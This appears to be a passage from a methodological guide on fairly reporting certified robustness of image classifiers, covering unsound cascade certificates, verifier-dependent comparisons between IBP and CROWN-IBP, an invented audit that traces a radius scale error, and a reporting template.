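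A plot can show both the results of individual networks and the best result at each radius. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at four radii and tested each one at radii from 0 to 0.45. They draw a faded line for every network and a bold line for the best network at each test radius, so a reader can see how close any single network comes to the best results.

### Cascades of networks

Wong and colleagues build a cascade by training each new network only on the images that the earlier ones can't certify. If no network certifies a test image, the cascade uses the last network's prediction.

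For Wong and colleagues' residual network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the cascade lowers the robust error from 46.1% to 36.4% but raises the natural error from 31.7% to 35.9%. A table with only a certified column would show the 9.7-point gain and omit the 4.2-point loss. Wong and colleagues expected this loss because a cascade pushes the natural and robust errors towards each other, and in this case the two end up half a point apart.

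The gain in certified accuracy isn't valid either. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that a cascade's certificate can be wrong even when the certificate from each of its networks is correct. For example, the cascade may certify an image as a cat using its second network, even though its first network certifies a perturbed copy inside the ball as a dog.

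To see how often this happens, Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The table shows five of their 15 settings.

| Setting | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1, large network | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3, large network | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, large network | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
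| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, small network | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255, large network | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

In every setting, accuracy under attack is below the claimed certified accuracy, and on MNIST in ℓ∞ it is far below. This would be impossible if the certificates were valid.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best single network. Their MNIST results support this in seven of eight settings. On CIFAR-10, however, the cascades' accuracy under attack was higher than the best single network's certified accuracy in all seven settings. This leaves open whether the cascades are more robust, because a stronger attack might lower their accuracy further.

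They could not test the cascade behind the 36.4%, because the released ℓ∞ cascades of residual networks contained only one network each. That cascade's certificate relies on the same faulty rule, so a table of certified accuracies should include the single network's 53.9% and leave out the cascade's 63.6%, which removes the apparent gain of almost ten points.

Other ensembles can have valid certificates. Mangal and colleagues propose a vote in which each network outputs a class and whether that prediction is certified. The ensemble certifies the winning class if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. This certificate is valid because only the uncertified votes can change within the ball.

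When three networks vote with equal weight, two certified votes for "cat" are enough to certify the ensemble's prediction, whatever the third network does. If each network certifies 50 of 100 images, the ensemble can certify 75, provided that exactly two networks certify each of those 75. Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to achieve on realistic datasets. A valid ensemble can have its own row in a table, with the number of networks next to its score.

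### Comparisons that inflate or hide a gain

The main results table in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* lists CROWN-IBP's errors beside the best errors from earlier papers, with footnotes on how the comparisons are unequal. According to one footnote, Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 times the test radius, although their own paper lists training radii equal to the test radii. The CROWN-IBP networks use the same factor, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

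#### A lead that depends on the verifier

At 2/255, the table gives a verified error of 46.03% for CROWN-IBP and 55.88% for the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues, a difference of almost ten points. The 55.88% comes from plain IBP bounds, whereas Gowal and colleagues had obtained 49.98% for the same network with their exact solver.

According to a footnote, the IBP figure is the fairer choice because exact solvers need much more computation. But according to another footnote, the CROWN-IBP network's error at this radius was computed with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore come from the verifier rather than from training.

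An exact solver could lower CROWN-IBP's published 46.03% but not raise it, so CROWN-IBP would lead by at least four points if both networks were verified exactly. It is unknown how much of the other six points would remain.

#### A gain that looks too small

At 8/255 the same table understates the benefit of CROWN-IBP. The best verified error for CROWN-IBP is 66.94%, only 1.5 points below the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues reported for IBP. According to the footnote, the 68.44% required an additional PGD loss during training, which CROWN-IBP did not use. Without that loss, the IBP error is 73.52%, which is 6.6 points higher than CROWN-IBP's. The best IBP network trained for the CROWN-IBP paper has an error of 70.81%, which is 3.9 points higher. These comparisons didn't settle which method is better at 8/255, because IBP outperformed CROWN-IBP after retuning.

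A table of CIFAR-10 scores without radii would understate how much the best CROWN-IBP network for 16/255 improves on the single residual network of Wong and colleagues. The CROWN-IBP network has a verified error of 76.80% at that radius, or a certified accuracy of 23.2%, and the residual network certifies 21.8%. But Wong and colleagues tested at 8/255, half the radius, where the CROWN-IBP network certifies at least 23.2%, and probably more. It also has the higher natural accuracy, 33.9% against 28.7%.

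#### Quoted and rerun baselines

A quoted baseline can differ widely from a rerun. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, Wong and colleagues published a robust error of 43.10% for their best single network. Gowal and colleagues reran the method, verified the result with their exact solver and got 26.92%. Their IBP network's error of 8.05% is about 35 points lower than the published figure but about 19 points lower than the rerun.

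A rerun can also give a baseline a worse result than the published one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rerun had an error of 49.96%, compared with the published 46.11%, probably in part because the published figure comes from a residual network that Gowal and colleagues did not include. When both figures exist, a fair table uses the better one and cites its source.

#### A worked selection

The next table applies the rules to candidates for a comparison of certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

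| Published result | Certified accuracy at 8/255 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single residual network, robust error 78.22% | 21.78% | Enter |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade, robust error 70.95% | none | Leave out; the certificate is unsound |
| Gowal and colleagues, IBP, verified error 67.96% | 32.04% | Enter; note the exact solver, the PGD loss and training at 8.8/255 |
| CROWN-IBP (2019), verified error 66.94% | 33.06% | Enter; note the IBP bounds and training at 8.8/255 |
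| CROWN-IBP (2019), verified error 76.80% at 16/255 | at least 23.20% | Enter as a lower bound |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues, robust error at 2/255 | none | Leave out; the error is under attack and the radius is smaller |
| Mao and colleagues, MTL-IBP, certified accuracy 35.41% | 35.41% | Enter; note the branch-and-bound verifier |

### Auditing a surprising claim

In an invented example, a new paper claims 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with 77% natural accuracy, and comes with code and weights. An audit can start with a check that takes minutes and move on to slower ones only if the claim still looks doubtful.

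#### Compare the claim with known results

The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in the earlier comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, and the best for ReLU networks is about 36%. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, no network's accuracy under attack exceeds 42.48% at this radius. At 2/255, the networks they trained with certified training methods have certified accuracies between 56% and 64% and natural accuracies between 67% and 79%. Both of the new paper's figures fit the results at 2/255 much better than those at 8/255.

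This makes a scale error likely but doesn't prove one. The benchmark uses a single seven-layer architecture, and a different design could do better.

#### Read the data loader

The auditor next looks for every operation between the image file and the verifier. The loader divides pixel values by 255, subtracts the CIFAR-10 means and divides by the larger set of standard deviations. The script then passes 8/255 to the verifier without rescaling it, so the pixel radius is only about 2/255.

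A search for the normalization constants should cover the whole repository, since the model may normalize the input a second time or the script may convert the radius elsewhere. The training code needs the same check, because the error may affect training, verification or both.

#### Move normalization into the model

To test this explanation, the auditor removes the normalization from the loader and makes it the model's first layer. The logits for unperturbed images should stay the same apart from rounding, and natural accuracy should still be 77%. If either changes, the auditor has moved the normalization incorrectly.

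Suppose the verifier is now run at 8/255 in pixel space and certifies only 3% of images. The original certificate doesn't cover the stated radius, but the network might still be robust there, and an attack can settle whether it is.

#### Save perturbed images and measure them

Before attacking, the auditor runs the paper's original attack code and saves the perturbed images. The auditor then undoes the normalization, multiplies by 255, subtracts the original images, and records the largest change in each channel. An attack needn't use the full radius on every value, so the auditor should measure many images.

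Here the largest changes are 1.98 steps in red, 1.95 in green and 2.10 in blue, instead of 8. The auditor should save the images as decimal numbers, because an 8-bit file would round all three changes to 2. JPEG files are unsuitable because compression also changes pixel values.

#### Attack at the true radius

In the last step, the auditor attacks the network within 8/255 in pixel space, using the same weights and images as the certification. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 test images. The network classifies 770 correctly, and the original code certifies 600 of these. The attack finds a perturbed copy that the network misclassifies for 430 of the certified images and for 160 of the other 170, so accuracy under attack is 18%.

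Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same images, so the claim of 60% at 8/255 is false as stated. In every row of the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, certified accuracy is no higher than accuracy under attack, though the gap can be tiny. Their IBP network for MNIST at 0.1 has a certified accuracy of 98.26% and an accuracy under attack of 98.27%.

An auditor who compares only the totals can miss an error. If an attack breaks 20 certified images but fails on 50 uncertified ones, accuracy under attack is still higher than certified accuracy. The auditor should therefore also compare the results image by image. For a deterministic certificate, a single successful attack inside the ball on a certified image shows that something is wrong.

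Randomized smoothing needs more care, because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Among 600 certified images, this means less than one wrong certificate on average, so chance could explain a single counterexample but not 430. The attack also has to change the smoothed classifier's vote, because fooling only the base network does not disprove the certificate.

Rounding errors can cause disputes about an adversarial example that lies exactly on the edge of the ball. For ordinary 8-bit images, the auditor can round the perturbed image to whole brightness steps and check that the network still misclassifies it. No value will have changed by more than eight steps, and anyone can check the result from lossless files of the original and rounded images.

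#### Correct the claim

The original proof may still be valid for a smaller ball. The green channel allows the smallest pixel change, so the 60% result holds at a pixel radius of 1.95/255, provided nothing else is wrong. The invented method seemed to lead SortNet by almost 20 points at 8/255, but it is about five points behind the best ReLU network at 2/255, even though its radius is slightly smaller, which makes the test easier.

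If the attack had broken no certified image, this would not have confirmed the claim, because the attack might have been too weak or used the same wrong scale. The auditor would then need to check the verifier itself, for example by running a different one on a few dozen of the certified images.

### A reporting template

Authors can spare readers most of this work by filling in the fields below for each model. The example uses Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and includes the details that their description leaves open.

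| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | dataset, image size, number of test images | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels, 10,000 images |
| Test ball | norm and radius | ℓ∞, 2/255 |
| Scale | pixel or normalized space; normalization constants | normalized inputs; radius apparently in pixel space |
| Clipping | whether the ball excludes invalid pixel values | not stated |
| Training | training radius and attack radius | 2/255 for the IBP loss, 4/255 for the attack |
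| Model | architecture and number of networks | one seven-layer convolutional network |
| Selection | images used to choose settings; number of seeds | test images; one run, with three-seed averages reported separately |
| Verifier | name and time limit, or failure probability | MN-BaB, 1,000 seconds per image |
| Accuracy | natural, under attack, certified | 78.82%, 67.69%, 64.41% |

If one model is tested at several radii, only the test ball and the last two accuracies need repeating for each radius. If the model changes between radii, each model needs its own copy of the template. When space is short, the most important fields can go in a table caption: "CIFAR-10, all 10,000 test images; ℓ∞ radius 2/255 in pixel space, without clipping; one network per row; MN-BaB, 1,000 seconds per image."
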